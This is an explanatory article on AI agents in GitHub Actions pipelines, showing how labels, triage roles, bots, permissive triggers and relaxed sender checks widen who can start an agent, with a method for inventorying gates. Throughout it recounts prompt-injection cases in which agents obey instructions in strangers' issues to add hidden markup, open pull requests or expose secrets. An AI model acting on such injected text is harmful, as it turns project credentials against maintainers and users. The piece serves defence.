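# How convenience features reopen security gates around AI agents in software pipelines, and how to detect it

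## What a security gate is in an agent pipeline, and how one reopens

A pipeline, or CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), is the automation that builds, tests and releases software when something happens in a code repository. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, has had its own pipeline service, GitHub Actions, since 2018. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) cites GitHub's figure of 71 million jobs a day, up from about 23 million in early 2024.

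Pipelines used to run only fixed scripts. Many now also run AI agents, programs in which a language model reads text, decides what to do next and uses tools to do it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer an agent action, a packaged workflow step that runs an agent (Claude Code Action, Codex Action and run-gemini-cli, respectively). *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of GitHub that found roughly 30,300 workflow files referring to the Claude action, 2,200 to Codex and 1,600 to Gemini. Some of those files are probably unused copies, but the practice is clearly common.

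AI agents in software pipelines sort bug reports, review proposed changes and write fixes. Many hold credentials that can alter the project, so maintainers put controls around them. Adding a convenience feature, such as a bot that applies labels, can quietly let through people a control used to stop, even though the control is still in the pipeline file.

### One run from start to end

When a user opens an issue to report that a program crashes on start-up, GitHub registers an "issues" event with the activity type "opened" and searches the repository's workflow files for matching triggers. For issue events, GitHub uses only the workflow files on the default branch, so a stranger cannot supply their own workflow.

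A workflow contains one or more jobs, each a series of steps. GitHub provides a fresh virtual machine for the run, called a runner, unless the project supplies its own machines. According to Microsoft's account of a flaw in Claude Code Action, the runner can hold repository contents, the text of issues and pull requests, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for outside services.

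One of the steps starts the agent. The agent action builds a prompt from the maintainers' instructions and the issue's title and body, and sends it to the model. The model responds with requests to use tools, such as searching the code, reading a file, running a command or posting a comment. The action carries these out and returns the results to the model, repeating until the task ends. Only what the agent wrote back, such as a label, a commit or a pull request, remains after the machine is gone. According to Google's *Meet your new AI coding teammate*, Google's agent action grew out of workflows its developers had built to automate issue triage and pull request reviews for their own project. Outside contributors noticed the workflows and asked for them.

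GitHub creates a credential called GITHUB_TOKEN for each job. It works only in the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job finishes, after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. Secrets, which are stored values such as the key used to call the model, last longer. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it.

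GitHub also limits what the GITHUB_TOKEN can trigger. If a job uses that token to push code or apply a label, the resulting event starts no further workflow, which prevents endless loops. GitHub exempts two events meant for deliberate dispatch, and some pull request events create runs that wait for approval. An app's token has no such limit. When users of Claude Code Action find that their tests do not run on Claude's commits, Anthropic advises them to stop passing the GITHUB_TOKEN and let the action authenticate as an app. The advice is reasonable for someone who wants tests to run, but following it also lets the agent's output start other automation.

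### Who can do what in a repository

GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles: read, triage, write, maintain and admin. The first three matter most here. In a public repository, any GitHub user can normally do what the read role allows.

| Action | Read | Triage | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open issues, comment, send a pull request from a fork | yes | yes | yes |
| View workflow runs | yes | yes | yes |
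| Apply or remove existing labels | no | yes | yes |
| Close or assign any issue | no | yes | yes |
| Create new labels | no | no | yes |
| Push code, merge pull requests | no | no | yes |
| Edit and run workflows, manage secrets | no | no | yes |

GitHub introduced the triage role in 2019. Before that, according to GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019), a project that wanted help with its issues had to give the helper full permission to change its source code. The new role made sense on the assumption that labels are only bookkeeping. The table lists the write role as the requirement for running a workflow, but that row covers only runs started by hand. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* includes "labeled" among the activities that can start one. So if a workflow is set to run when a label is added, a triage member can start it by adding the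 label, unless a further check stops the run.

Outsiders propose code through a fork pull request, which they send from their own copy of the repository. The ordinary pull request trigger uses the workflow file from the proposed merge, which the outsider controls, so GitHub withholds secrets from these runs and makes their GITHUB_TOKEN read-only. A first-time contributor may also have to wait for someone with write access to approve the run. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes another trigger, which takes the workflow from the project's default branch and gives it full credentials so that it can label or comment on outsiders' proposals. Runs that start from an issue or a comment also use the project's workflow file, and the fork restrictions do not apply to them. A stranger's bug report can therefore reach an agent that holds real credentials, even though the same person's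 code would run without them under the ordinary pull request trigger.

### Why text from strangers matters more

Prompt injection is text written to make an AI agent follow it as an instruction. It works because the model receives the maintainers' instructions and a stranger's bug report as text in the same input, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An injected instruction can make a chatbot without tools give the user a bad answer, but an agent in a pipeline can act on the instruction with the project's own permissions.

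Microsoft found a bot in a fork of a large documentation project that answered every new issue and had tools to search the repository, read files and open pull requests. Someone filed what looked like a feature request for diagnostics. The bot followed the steps in the request, added hidden hostile markup to a documentation page and opened a pull request. A maintainer or an automatic merge would still have had to accept the change, and Microsoft believes the actor was using the fork to rehearse. But the person who filed the issue got a change as far as a pull request without having write access.

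How often such attacks work depends heavily on the set-up. Isbarov and colleagues ran eleven attack scenarios in live, disposable repositories, against five workflows built on agents from four providers. Every provider was susceptible to at least one high-severity attack. However, they tested configurations in which an outside contribution starts the agent without human approval, and for Gemini they swapped in a more permissive trigger so that secrets would be available. The result therefore doesn't show how many real projects are exposed. They also report that leading models increasingly resist instructions in the body of an issue or pull request. Results were worse when an outsider added configuration files to a pull request and the agent loaded them as the project's own guidance.

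GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that agents in its own product "cannot be trusted by default", and notes that everything in an Actions job shares one zone of trust. This suits fixed scripts, but when a job includes an agent, a single successful injection can reach whatever else the job can reach.

### Four questions that define a gate

A gate is a control that is meant to let only certain people or programs start a run, supply its input or use its credentials. To find the gates around an agent, ask of each run:

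1. Who may start it?
2. Whose text does it read?
3. Which credentials does it hold?
4. What may it change?

Most of the vendors' default protections restrict who may start a run. On issue and pull request events, Claude Code Action rejects users who trigger it without write access, and on every event it rejects bots that the maintainers have not listed. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* admits only users with write access by default, and GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes a similar default for GitHub's agentic workflows.

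Such a check does not control what text the agent reads. A maintainer who is allowed to start the agent may point it at an issue that a stranger wrote. Isbarov and colleagues make the same point about manual approval, which stops the attack only when the maintainer withholds it and the agent never runs. Once the maintainer approves the run, the exposure returns. The pipeline therefore needs a separate gate based on who wrote the text. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a gate that grades content by its author's standing and by whether the project has merged it, and that lets a workflow set a minimum grade.

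Anyone who has secured a pipeline will be more familiar with limits on credentials and permitted changes. The workflow file can narrow the GITHUB_TOKEN's permissions and leave out secrets the job does not need, and the agent's settings can limit its tools. Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two", which says no agent workflow should combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. The rule is a good check on how much harm a run could do, but it does not cover who can start the run. Conveniences such as labels do much of their damage by changing who can.

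### Reopened, opened on purpose, or broken

A reopened gate is still in the configuration but now lets through people or programs that the maintainers meant to keep out. This definition depends on the maintainers' intent, which a configuration file rarely records.

Maintainers also open gates deliberately. Claude Code Action has a setting that admits named users without write access, and Codex Action has lists of extra people and bots who may start it. Maintainers who use these settings to let newcomers start a harmless sorting agent can say who is able to start it.

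In other cases, the software that enforces the gate is flawed. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* describes a version of the write-access check that trusted automated actors without looking up their permissions. The flaw that Microsoft reported in April 2026 involved credentials. Claude Code ran shell commands in an environment without the secrets, but its file-reading tool worked outside that protection. Anthropic fixed this in early May. A maintainer who followed the documentation exactly could still have had either flaw. Updating the software fixes flaws like these, but it does not fix a label rule that the wrong people can satisfy.

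An investigator can classify a case by comparing whom the maintainers believe the gate admits with whom it should admit according to its settings and documentation. If these differ, the gate has reopened. If they match but the software behaves differently, the software has a flaw. If all three match, the opening is the maintainers' choice, though it may be an unwise one.

Many cases are hard to classify. Suppose a maintainer lists a helper bot as a permitted sender, and a year later a colleague extends that bot to act on requests from anyone. The exception was deliberate but its present effect is not, so this counts as a reopened gate. Gates left open by old defaults are a different case. The GITHUB_TOKEN could originally read and write almost everything in a repository. As Houwing recounts, GitHub made it read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories.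 Two projects with identical workflow files can therefore give their agents different powers if the file sets no permissions. The older project's gate was never shut, but its maintainers may believe it is, just as they might with a reopened gate, and they would find the problem the same way.

The hardest example to classify comes from August 2026. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a label-started run that a maintainer had properly authorised. The action was supposed to ignore comments posted after that authorisation, but a triage member could use ordinary label rights to move the cut-off and get later text into a run that could push code. Jha's company, which sells security testing, demonstrated this with synthetic credentials and local repositories, and Anthropic validated the report as high severity. The gate on who may start the run worked,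 but the gate on whose text the run reads failed. The cause was a software flaw, but it mattered only in projects configured to let people below the write role handle the trigger label.

### An invented repository

The rest of the argument uses one example, a public repository with 4 maintainers, who have write access, and 10 people who have triage access only. One agent reads and sorts each new issue. A second agent fixes code and starts when someone applies the label "agent-fix" to an issue. Its workflow checks only the label's name.

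By default, Claude Code Action and Codex Action would reject a run started by a triage member, so suppose the second workflow doesn't enforce such a sender check, either because the maintainers start the agent from their own script or because they relaxed the check. The agent reads the issue, which anyone on the internet may have written, and proposes fixes using a token that can change code. The label is the gate that controls who can start the agent.

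When the 4 maintainers wrote that rule, only they could apply labels, so "agent-fix" meant that one of them had read the issue and wanted the agent to work on it. Later, to get help with the backlog, they gave 10 volunteers the triage role and added the sorting agent. The volunteers can now apply the label, and the sorting agent may be able to as well. If the sorting agent applies it using a token other than the GITHUB_TOKEN, the label will start the second agent, and a stranger's issue may have prompted the sorting agent to apply it.

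The second workflow has not changed. A reviewer would still see its condition on the label's name, and its runs finish normally, so the 4 maintainers might not notice that others can now start the second agent.

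## Listing the gates and working out who can pass each one

The 4 maintainers of the invented repository cannot tell from the fixing agent's workflow file who can start the agent. To find out, they need to list the runs that matter, the gates around each run, and the people and programs that can pass those gates.

### Which workflows to list

The list starts with every workflow that runs an agent. Searching for the names of the agent actions will find the obvious ones. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, also count workflows that call an agent's command-line program from an ordinary script step, so the search should include those program names. GitHub's own agentic workflows also belong on the list. They give the agent read-only access by default and leave changes to separate jobs with their own permissions.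 But according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), those protections do not cover workflows that grant write permission directly or add custom jobs.

The list should also include workflows that run no agent but share something with a workflow that does. The two may use the same publishing token or the same cache, a store of files that one run saves to speed up later runs. Houwing describes 2024 research in which Adnan Khan showed that a workflow with no secrets and a token that cannot write can still plant harmful files in a shared cache, which can then be used to attack a release workflow. Machines that a project supplies itself can also carry files from one job to the next. GitHub warns that these machines may not start clean, and that anyone who can fork the repository and open a pull request can compromise one. If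 a release job uses the same machine as an agent, it belongs on the list.

### What to record about each one

A useful inventory lists each workflow's trigger, conditions, token permissions, secrets and agent tools, along with what happens to the agent's output. Wang and colleagues give a simplified example from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Any user can start the workflow by opening an issue. Codex reads the title and body and returns a list of labels, which a second job applies. The second job runs no agent and looks routine, but a stranger's text has influenced which labels it applies.

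An agent action may not check who is calling it. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 candidate AI actions, and only 21 had a setting for this. The sample was loose and included 301 actions that don't use a language model, but the share is below 3% even without them. The count covers settings that an action offers to workflow authors, so it could miss checks in an action's code. Still, the default sender checks in Claude Code Action and Codex Action look unusual. With most other actions, maintainers have to add the gate themselves.

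The next step is to rewrite each gate as a sentence that someone could prove false. "Only the 4 people with write access can start the fixing run" can be tested by having a volunteer with the triage role try to start it, while "A label protects the agent" is too vague to test. Whoever set up the gate should write this sentence before anyone works out who can actually pass it, because it is easy to decide afterwards that the result was the plan all along.

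### Where the settings live

A workflow file holds only some of the facts that the inventory needs.

| What to find out | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Trigger, conditions, secrets the job uses, the agent's tools and permitted users | Workflow file |
| What the GITHUB_TOKEN may do | Workflow file; if it sets no permissions, the repository or organisation default |
| Whether workflows may approve pull requests | Actions settings |
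| Which outsiders' pull request runs wait for approval | Actions settings |
| Which people, apps and events may start workflows at all | Actions policies for the repository, organisation or enterprise |
| Who may push to or merge into a branch | Branch rules and rulesets |
| Who holds which role | Access list, team membership, organisation-wide base permissions, custom roles |
| Which apps can act in the repository | Installed apps and their permissions |
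| When a bot acts, and at whose request | The bot's own configuration file or its vendor's documentation |
| Who can push with a key instead of an account | Deploy keys |

Someone with administrator rights has to do part of this work, because GitHub's API returns most organisation-wide Actions settings only to credentials that can read administration data. Anyone who can read a repository can view its rulesets.

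Older repositories need checking even when the current default is safe, because they may still have the broad GITHUB_TOKEN default. They may also still let workflows approve pull requests. Houwing reports that GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022, but left approval on to avoid breaking existing projects. Where it is still on, a workflow's approval may satisfy a rule that the maintainers wrote to require a second person.

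The approval rule for outsiders has three levels. It can hold runs from first-time contributors who are new to GitHub, from all first-time contributors, or from all outside contributors. If an inventory lists only "approval required", a reader can't tell whether someone with one accepted typo fix still has to wait.

Role names can also be misleading. On GitHub's enterprise cloud plan, the only one with custom repository roles, a person whose role looks like "read" may be able to pass a label gate. Pulumi's *OrganizationRepositoryRole* (2026), documentation for a tool that manages GitHub settings as code, includes an example role with read access plus the right to apply labels. GitHub also gives organisation owners admin access to every repository, and warns that a deploy key keeps working for anyone who has a copy, even after they leave the organisation.

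Actions policies are the newest place to look for gates. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes them as an allow list of people, apps and events that GitHub checks before a run begins. They left preview on 17 September 2026 (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*) and can now apply to a single workflow file. The list should record whether each policy is active or in evaluate mode. A policy in evaluate mode isn't yet a gate, because GitHub reports what it would have blocked but lets the run proceed.

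These policies can change who can start a run even when no one edits a file. The pull_request_target trigger lets outsiders' pull requests start runs with full credentials. GitHub announced in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) that public repositories would stop accepting this trigger unless a policy allows it, so an inventory from November could be wrong in December. The new default does not cover runs started by comments, which carry the same risk according to *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026).

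### Calculating reach

A run's reach is the set of people and programs that can actually cause it, directly or through other automation. A graph of people, programs and events makes this exact, with an arrow from *x* to *y* when *x* can cause *y*. The run's reach is then every person or program with a path to its trigger.

To calculate it:

1. List every person and program that can cause the trigger event directly.
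2. For each program on the list, add everyone who can make it do the thing that put it there.
3. Repeat step 2 for any programs just added, and stop when a round adds nobody.

In symbols, if *R*₀ is the list from step 1, each round gives *R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ {*x* : *x* can make a program in *R*ₙ take its step towards the trigger}. The reach is the first *R*ₙ that equals *R*ₙ₊₁. The process always ends because a finite number of accounts and programs can act on a repository. "Anyone with a GitHub account" can be a single point in the graph, and adding it to the set covers every account holder.

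Each arrow should lead to a specific event. If a bot can apply only the labels "bug" and "docs", it has no arrow to "agent-fix", and an arrow to labels in general would overstate what the bot can do. Leaving out a real arrow is a worse mistake than including a false one, so uncertain arrows should be included and marked as unconfirmed.

Everyone with write access usually belongs on the list of people who can pass a gate, whatever the workflow's own conditions. By default they can trigger workflows, and GitHub notes that an attacker with repository access could previously change a workflow file to run malicious code. In a project where 40 people have write access, it may therefore be false that only the release manager can publish.

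An attack in April 2026 on elementary-data, a package on the Python index PyPI, followed this kind of path. Fiedler and Larson describe a workflow that started on comments and put the comment's text straight into a shell script. With one comment on a pull request, the attacker gained the use of a token that could write to the repository, then committed a malicious file and pushed a release tag. The project's own release pipeline published the result. The attack did not depend on an AI agent, but the method for working out who could cause a release would be the same with one. A stranger could control the comment workflow, and that workflow could cause a release, so a stranger could cause a release.

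### From 4 people to 14 to anyone

In the invented repository, the fixing agent starts only when someone adds "agent-fix" to an issue. When the maintainers wrote that rule, only the four of them could add it.

The 10 volunteers with the triage role can apply any existing label, which brings the step 1 count to 14 people. The triage role can also add labels through the API (GitHub, *Expanding REST API support for triage and maintain roles*, 2020), so a script running under a volunteer's account can start the agent. The sorting agent doesn't add to the count, because in this repository it labels issues with the GITHUB_TOKEN, and labels applied with that token don't start workflows.

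Now suppose the maintainers install a small app that labels new issues by keyword. If a title contains "typo", the app adds "agent-fix", since correcting typos seems a safe job for an agent. The app has its own token, so its labels do start workflows. Step 1 now gives the 14 people and the app. Step 2 shows that anyone who can open an issue can make the app add the label by putting "typo" in the title. The rest of the issue can contain unrelated instructions, and the fixing agent will read them.

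| State of the repository | Can add the label directly | Can make a program add it | People in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers only | 4 maintainers | Nobody | 4 |
| Volunteers join | 4 maintainers, 10 volunteers | Nobody | 14 |
| Keyword app installed | The same 14, and the app | Anyone who can open an issue | Anyone with a GitHub account |

Each file and settings page looks fine on its own. The fixing workflow still has the condition the maintainers wrote. The volunteers have the role GitHub recommends for people who manage issues without write access. The app's configuration pairs a word with a label, and a labelling app needs its permission to edit issues. A reviewer could approve each of these separately, and would notice the problem only by following the label from the app to the agent.

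Real bots can have longer chains. Rust Forge's *Autolabels*, a guide to the Rust programming language project's bot, describes labels that the bot applies when someone opens an issue, when a pull request touches certain files, or when another label appears. In one example, the bot adds "I-prioritize" to an issue that receives any of five other labels, with some exceptions. The guide presents these labels as an aid to sorting. If another project copied this setup and let the final label start an agent, its maintainers would have to count everyone who could cause any of the five labels to be applied. They would also have to know about the bot's configuration file, which is separate from the workflow files.

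### The finished inventory

The table below shows the completed inventory after the maintainers have installed the keyword app. It includes a release workflow, which runs no agent but restores a cache that the fixing agent's job can write to.

| | Sorting agent | Fixing agent | Release workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New issue | Label added to an issue | New version tag |
| Condition in the file | None | Label is "agent-fix" | None |
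| Input from others | Issue text, from anyone | Issue text, from anyone | Cache shared with the fixing agent |
| Token can | Edit issues | Change code | Read code |
| Secrets | Model key | Model key | Model-free; package publishing token |
| Agent's tools | Read files, add labels | Edit files, run tests, propose fixes | No agent |
| Relevant settings elsewhere | None found | Triage role, keyword app | Write role, tag rules |
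| Gate as a sentence | "Anyone can start this, but it can change only issues" | "Only the 4 maintainers can start this" | "Only the 4 maintainers can start this or supply its files" |
| Intended reach | Anyone | 4 | 4 |
| Calculated reach | Anyone | Anyone | At least 4; anyone, if the fixing agent can push a tag that starts workflows |
| Result | Open on purpose | Reopened | Cache gate fails; check tag rights |

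The sorting agent and the fixing agent have the same calculated reach, but only the fixing agent has a reopened gate. The release workflow has a problem even if its starting reach is still 4, because a stranger may influence the files it builds from. Scanners can fill in many of the entries that come from workflow files, but someone has to supply the intended reach and any settings stored outside those files.

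### What the calculation cannot settle

If a workflow only looks for a fixed phrase in a comment, anyone who can comment can pass the check by typing it. It is harder to work out who can pass when an agent reads the text and decides. In the simplified Codex example, the second job applies whatever labels the agent returns, so a stranger might persuade the agent to return a label that the maintainers did not expect. How often that works depends on the model and the prompt, but the graph can only include an arrow or leave it out. The cautious choice is to draw the arrow unless ordinary code rejects every label outside a fixed list. That will produce some false alarms, particularly with models that resist injected instructions well.

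It can also be unclear who can direct an app, because its permissions only cover what it may do. A hosted bot with permission to edit issues might act on requests from maintainers only or from any commenter, and its vendor could change this without touching the repository. If the documentation doesn't make this clear, the maintainers can ask the vendor or try the bot in a test repository. Until they know, they should list the bot in the inventory as open to anyone who can send it input.

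Other gates exist only as habits. Perhaps all 14 people in the invented project read an issue carefully before adding "agent-fix", but GitHub does not require it. Approval of outsiders' pull requests is partly a habit too. GitHub holds the run until someone with write access approves it, and GitHub's *Approve runs from forks* tells that person to inspect the changes first, especially changes to workflow files. GitHub enforces the approval but cannot enforce the inspection, so the inventory should describe them in separate sentences and mark the inspection as a habit.

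Step 2 follows programs but not people, on the assumption that people, unlike programs, use judgement. That assumption fails if a volunteer adds the "agent-fix" label whenever someone asks for it. Even without the keyword app, anyone could then start the agent by asking, although the calculated reach would be 14. The maintainers can check past issues to see how often volunteers refused requests for the label.

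## Triggers and sender checks: who may start the agent

The first step in calculating reach is to list everyone who can directly cause the trigger event. That list depends on which trigger the maintainers chose and whether anything checks the sender before the agent starts. GitHub decides how the triggers behave. The sender check comes from the agent action or from a condition in the workflow file, and changing one line can remove it.

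### Five triggers compared

The table shows what happens when an outsider causes each event in a public repository.

| Trigger | Event | Whose workflow file runs | Secrets available | Must a person approve the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pull_request | Someone opens or updates a fork pull request | The outsider's, from the proposed merge | No, and the token is read-only | Sometimes, depending on the approval setting |
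| pull_request_target | The same | The project's, from the default branch | Yes | No |
| issues | Someone opens or changes an issue | The project's, from the default branch | Yes | No |
| issue_comment | Someone comments on an issue or pull request | The project's, from the default branch | Yes | No |
| workflow_run | Another workflow starts or finishes | The project's, from the default branch | Yes | No |

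The last column has had an exception since July 2026. If a run in a public repository looks malicious, GitHub now holds it until someone with write access approves it in a web session (GitHub, 2026). The measure targets attackers who use stolen credentials to push harmful workflow files. A stranger who writes a hostile issue for an agent to read doesn't push a file, so the hold may not stop the resulting run.

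The workflow_run trigger, the least familiar of the five, lets a project split a job in two. The first workflow tests an outsider's code without secrets, and the second picks up the results and posts a comment. GitHub (2020) gave this example when it introduced the trigger. The second run has secrets and a write token, so the split is safe only if that run treats files from the first as untrusted data. If an agent in the second run summarises test results, the outsider's code may have written the text the agent reads.

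### Why pull_request_target exists, and how a checkout defeats it

When a pull request from a fork starts a workflow through the ordinary pull_request trigger, GitHub gives the workflow a read-only token, so it cannot even label the pull request. GitHub (2020) added the pull_request_target trigger so that maintainers could safely label and comment on pull requests from forks. An outsider's pull request still starts the workflow and supplies some text, but all the code that runs comes from the project, so GitHub can trust the workflow with a token that has write access.

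Developers often want to do more than add labels. For instance, their tests may need a password for a private package registry, which the ordinary trigger withholds. They switch to pull_request_target and add a checkout step, which copies the outsider's version of the code onto the runner. Copying the code does not run it, as GitHub explains, but a later step that builds or tests it does. The outsider controls the build script, the test command and the list of dependencies, so the outsider's code runs with the project's secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request".

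Agents add another reason to switch triggers. Under the ordinary trigger, a fork pull request has no access to the model key, so an agent meant to review outsiders' code cannot call its model. Changing the trigger gives the agent access to the key. GitHub's guidance allows a workflow to check out the outsider's code if it only inspects the code as data and never executes it. A review agent can break this condition even if it never runs the project's tests, because it can follow instructions in configuration files that the outsider added, as in the tests by Isbarov and colleagues.

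Gemini CLI, the program inside Google's agent action, had a related weakness. In interactive use, it asks the user to confirm that a folder is trustworthy before it loads the settings stored there. In unattended runs, it used to trust the folder automatically, so an outsider's settings could take effect if the workflow had checked out code from their fork. Google now requires the workflow's author to declare trust explicitly for unattended runs. However, the author can declare it once for all future runs, without seeing any particular folder. A maintainer who adds the declaration to fix a failing review workflow may bring back the old behaviour.

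Fiedler and Larson list several attacks on Python packages that began with pull_request_target. In December 2024, attackers used a workflow with this trigger to get into Ultralytics and put malicious releases on PyPI. The March 2026 attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx began with a faulty workflow in Trivy, a security tool that one of their credentials depended on, so neither project could have found the workflow by searching its own repository.

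In November 2025, attackers compromised PostHog, an analytics company, through an ordinary helper workflow with a permissive trigger. Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that they exploited a GitHub Actions weakness to steal credentials from PostHog and AsyncAPI, then used the credentials to seed Shai-Hulud 2.0, which spread by stealing secrets from infected packages. Fiedler and Larson argue that the maintainers in their own cases weren't careless, because the unsafe version of a workflow differs from the safe one by one line. That seems fair, but it also means that a reviewer who approved the safe version has to check every later edit.

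### What GitHub has changed since December 2025

Until 8 December 2025, a pull_request_target run took its workflow file from the branch the pull request targeted. If a project fixed a flawed workflow on its default branch but left the old copy on a release branch, an outsider could run the old copy by opening a pull request against the release branch. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) reports that attackers had exploited workflows that maintainers believed they had fixed. The run now always takes its workflow file from the default branch.

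The same change affected environments, which are named sets of secrets that a project can reserve for certain branches. GitHub now checks these branch rules against the branch on which the run executes. For pull_request_target, that is the default branch, even when the event came from a stranger's fork. A rule that reserves secrets for the default branch therefore does not keep them from these runs. GitHub also warned that some existing branch rules would stop matching. As a last resort, it suggests disabling the rules for the affected jobs, which a maintainer in a hurry might well do first.

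In June 2026 GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its standard checkout step, which refuses to fetch a fork's code in pull_request_target runs and in workflow_run runs that follow a pull request. The refusal has limits:

- It does not apply to runs started by comments.
- It does not stop a script that fetches the code with another tool.
- It does not block code from an unrelated repository.
- An author can switch it off with a setting called allow-unsafe-pr-checkout.

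GitHub chose that name so that reviewers would notice it. It also backported the refusal to older supported versions of the checkout step, but only workflows that follow a major version receive it automatically, and those pinned to an exact version have to upgrade. Pinning is good practice because it stops a compromised action from reaching a project unannounced, but here it also delays a fix. An inventory should therefore record the exact checkout version beside each trigger.

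GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced another limit that month. If people without write access can start a run, that run can now read the default branch's cache but not write to it, unless the workflow opts out.

The broadest change is the default block on pull_request_target in public repositories. GitHub postponed it from 2 November to 2 December 2026 and scheduled two rehearsals of two hours each, during which affected runs failed with an error message. The block does not replace existing event policies, so a project that wrote a permissive policy earlier in the year would keep it.

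When a labelling workflow stops, maintainers can allow the trigger again for that one file or for the whole repository. An exception for the whole repository is quicker to write and saves trouble with the next workflow, but it also covers workflows that nobody has written yet. The Python Software Foundation took a slower route in the main Python organisation, moving repositories off the insecure triggers before turning on an event policy. In mid-November, Larson was still moving the last few repositories there, while the organisation that holds PyPI's code already had a policy.

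None of this restricts who can start an agent through `issues` or `issue_comment`, the natural triggers for an agent that sorts bug reports or answers when someone mentions it. Workflows that use these triggers have to rely on the sender check.

### Approval for first-time contributors

In April 2021, GitHub began holding workflow runs from first-time contributors until someone with write access approved them. In July, after feedback from maintainers, it made the rule adjustable. GitHub says the rule is meant to prevent "compute abuse", in which strangers use the free machines for their own computing. The rule was not designed to control who may start an AI agent.

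At two of the three levels, a contributor no longer counts as a first-timer once the project has merged one of their changes, even a spelling correction in the documentation. Their later pull requests start workflows without anyone reviewing them first, and nothing in the settings shows this. An attacker can therefore send a harmless correction first and wait for a maintainer to merge it.

The risk depends on where the job runs. A newcomer gains little from a job on GitHub's own machines with no secrets and a read-only token, but on a machine that the project supplies, their code may reach files and networks that other jobs use. Projects with such machines have good reason to choose the strictest level, which holds runs from all outside contributors, even those with many accepted changes.

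Even the setting "require approval for all external contributors" covers only the ordinary pull request triggers. The Hacker News (2026) notes that pull_request_target starts without manual approval, and so do issue and comment triggers. A maintainer who reads the setting's name could easily assume that every run an outsider starts must wait for approval.

### Checks built into agent actions

Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* examined four popular actions: Claude Code Action (found in over 12,000 public workflows), run-gemini-cli (over 1,000), Codex Action and GitHub's AI Inference. Only Claude Code Action and Codex Action have a built-in check that whoever triggers them has write access. The other two leave that check to the workflow's author. Wiz also names three more actions without one, including Anthropic's separate action for security reviews,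 so you can't tell from the vendor whether an action has the check.

A missing sender check is more dangerous when the agent can do more. According to Wiz, AI Inference cannot write files, run shell commands or push code, though an optional connection to GitHub's tools lets it open pull requests. Google's action can write files and push code, and has limited shell access. A stranger who starts AI Inference may waste some model credit, but one who starts Google's action might change the project if the token allows it.

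Even Google overlooked the sender check in its own repository for Gemini CLI. Its triage workflow put the title and body of each new issue into the agent's prompt. The agent had a model key, a Google Cloud token, a GITHUB_TOKEN with write access, and tools for editing issues. Daelman's company, Aikido Security, showed in a private copy with test credentials that an issue could make the agent publish its secrets. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Aikido, which sells a scanner for the problem, found the same pattern at five or more Fortune 500 companies, but had confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows.

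For actions without a check, Wiz recommends a condition on the author's association, GitHub's label for how the writer of a comment relates to the repository. The condition admits owners, members and collaborators. This is much better than no check, but looser than a check for write access, because "collaborator" covers anyone the project has invited in any role and "member" covers everyone in the organisation that owns the repository. In the invented repository, the 10 volunteers with triage access would pass a check that the 4 maintainers might think admits only themselves. If the maintainers also admitted "contributor" to welcome regular helpers, anyone with a merged change would pass, even if that change only fixed a spelling mistake.

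GitHub's Actions policies, which administrators can set by repository role, are a stricter alternative (GitHub, 2026). Such a policy could protect a workflow even if its agent action performs no checks, and a later edit to the workflow file would not remove the policy.

### Settings that relax the check

The two actions with built-in checks also have settings that loosen them.

| Setting | Action | Convenience | Who then gets in |
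|---|---|---|---|
| allowed_non_write_users | Claude Code Action | The agent can sort or answer issues from the public | The people listed, or anyone with a GitHub account if the value is an asterisk |
| allowed_bots | Claude Code Action | The agent can work on what other bots produce, such as dependency updates | Any app with a listed name and anyone who can make it act, or every GitHub app if the value is an asterisk |
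| allow-users | Codex Action | The same as allowed_non_write_users | The people listed, or anyone with a GitHub account if the value is an asterisk |
| allow-bots | Codex Action | The same as allowed_bots | Every GitHub app, before OpenAI changed the check |

People have sensible reasons to use all four. An agent that sorts new issues is nearly useless if it ignores strangers, who file most issues in many projects. In the invented repository, the sorting agent would need allowed_non_write_users set to an asterisk under Claude Code Action. The inventory already records the agent's intended reach as "anyone", so the setting would match what the maintainers want.

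The two products differ in what an outsider can do after getting in. Daelman reports that when the asterisk let an attacker start a Claude workflow, Aikido could "almost always" get a privileged GITHUB_TOKEN out of it, even if Claude fetched the outsider's text with its own tools instead of receiving it in the prompt. Daelman considers a Codex workflow vulnerable only if its author has also weakened safety-strategy, a second setting that by default removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner. That default helps, but an outsider can still influence a later job if it acts on the agent's answer, as in the Codex labelling example.

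### Why a name ending in "[bot]" proves little

GitHub gives every app an account name that ends in "[bot]". Both built-in checks used this ending to recognise apps, apparently on the assumption that the repository's maintainers had installed any app acting in it. Wiz found that this assumption is wrong for public repositories, where an app can open an issue without being installed. Any GitHub user can register an app, so a workflow that admits all bots also admits any stranger who takes a few minutes to register one.

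Listing a bot by name is safer, but the check only compares text, so a different app that later takes the same name will also pass. A stranger may be able to claim the name if the vendor deletes its app or if a maintainer lists a name that no one has registered. Wiz calls these cases "dangling GitHub Apps", by analogy with web domains that lapse while other sites still link to them.

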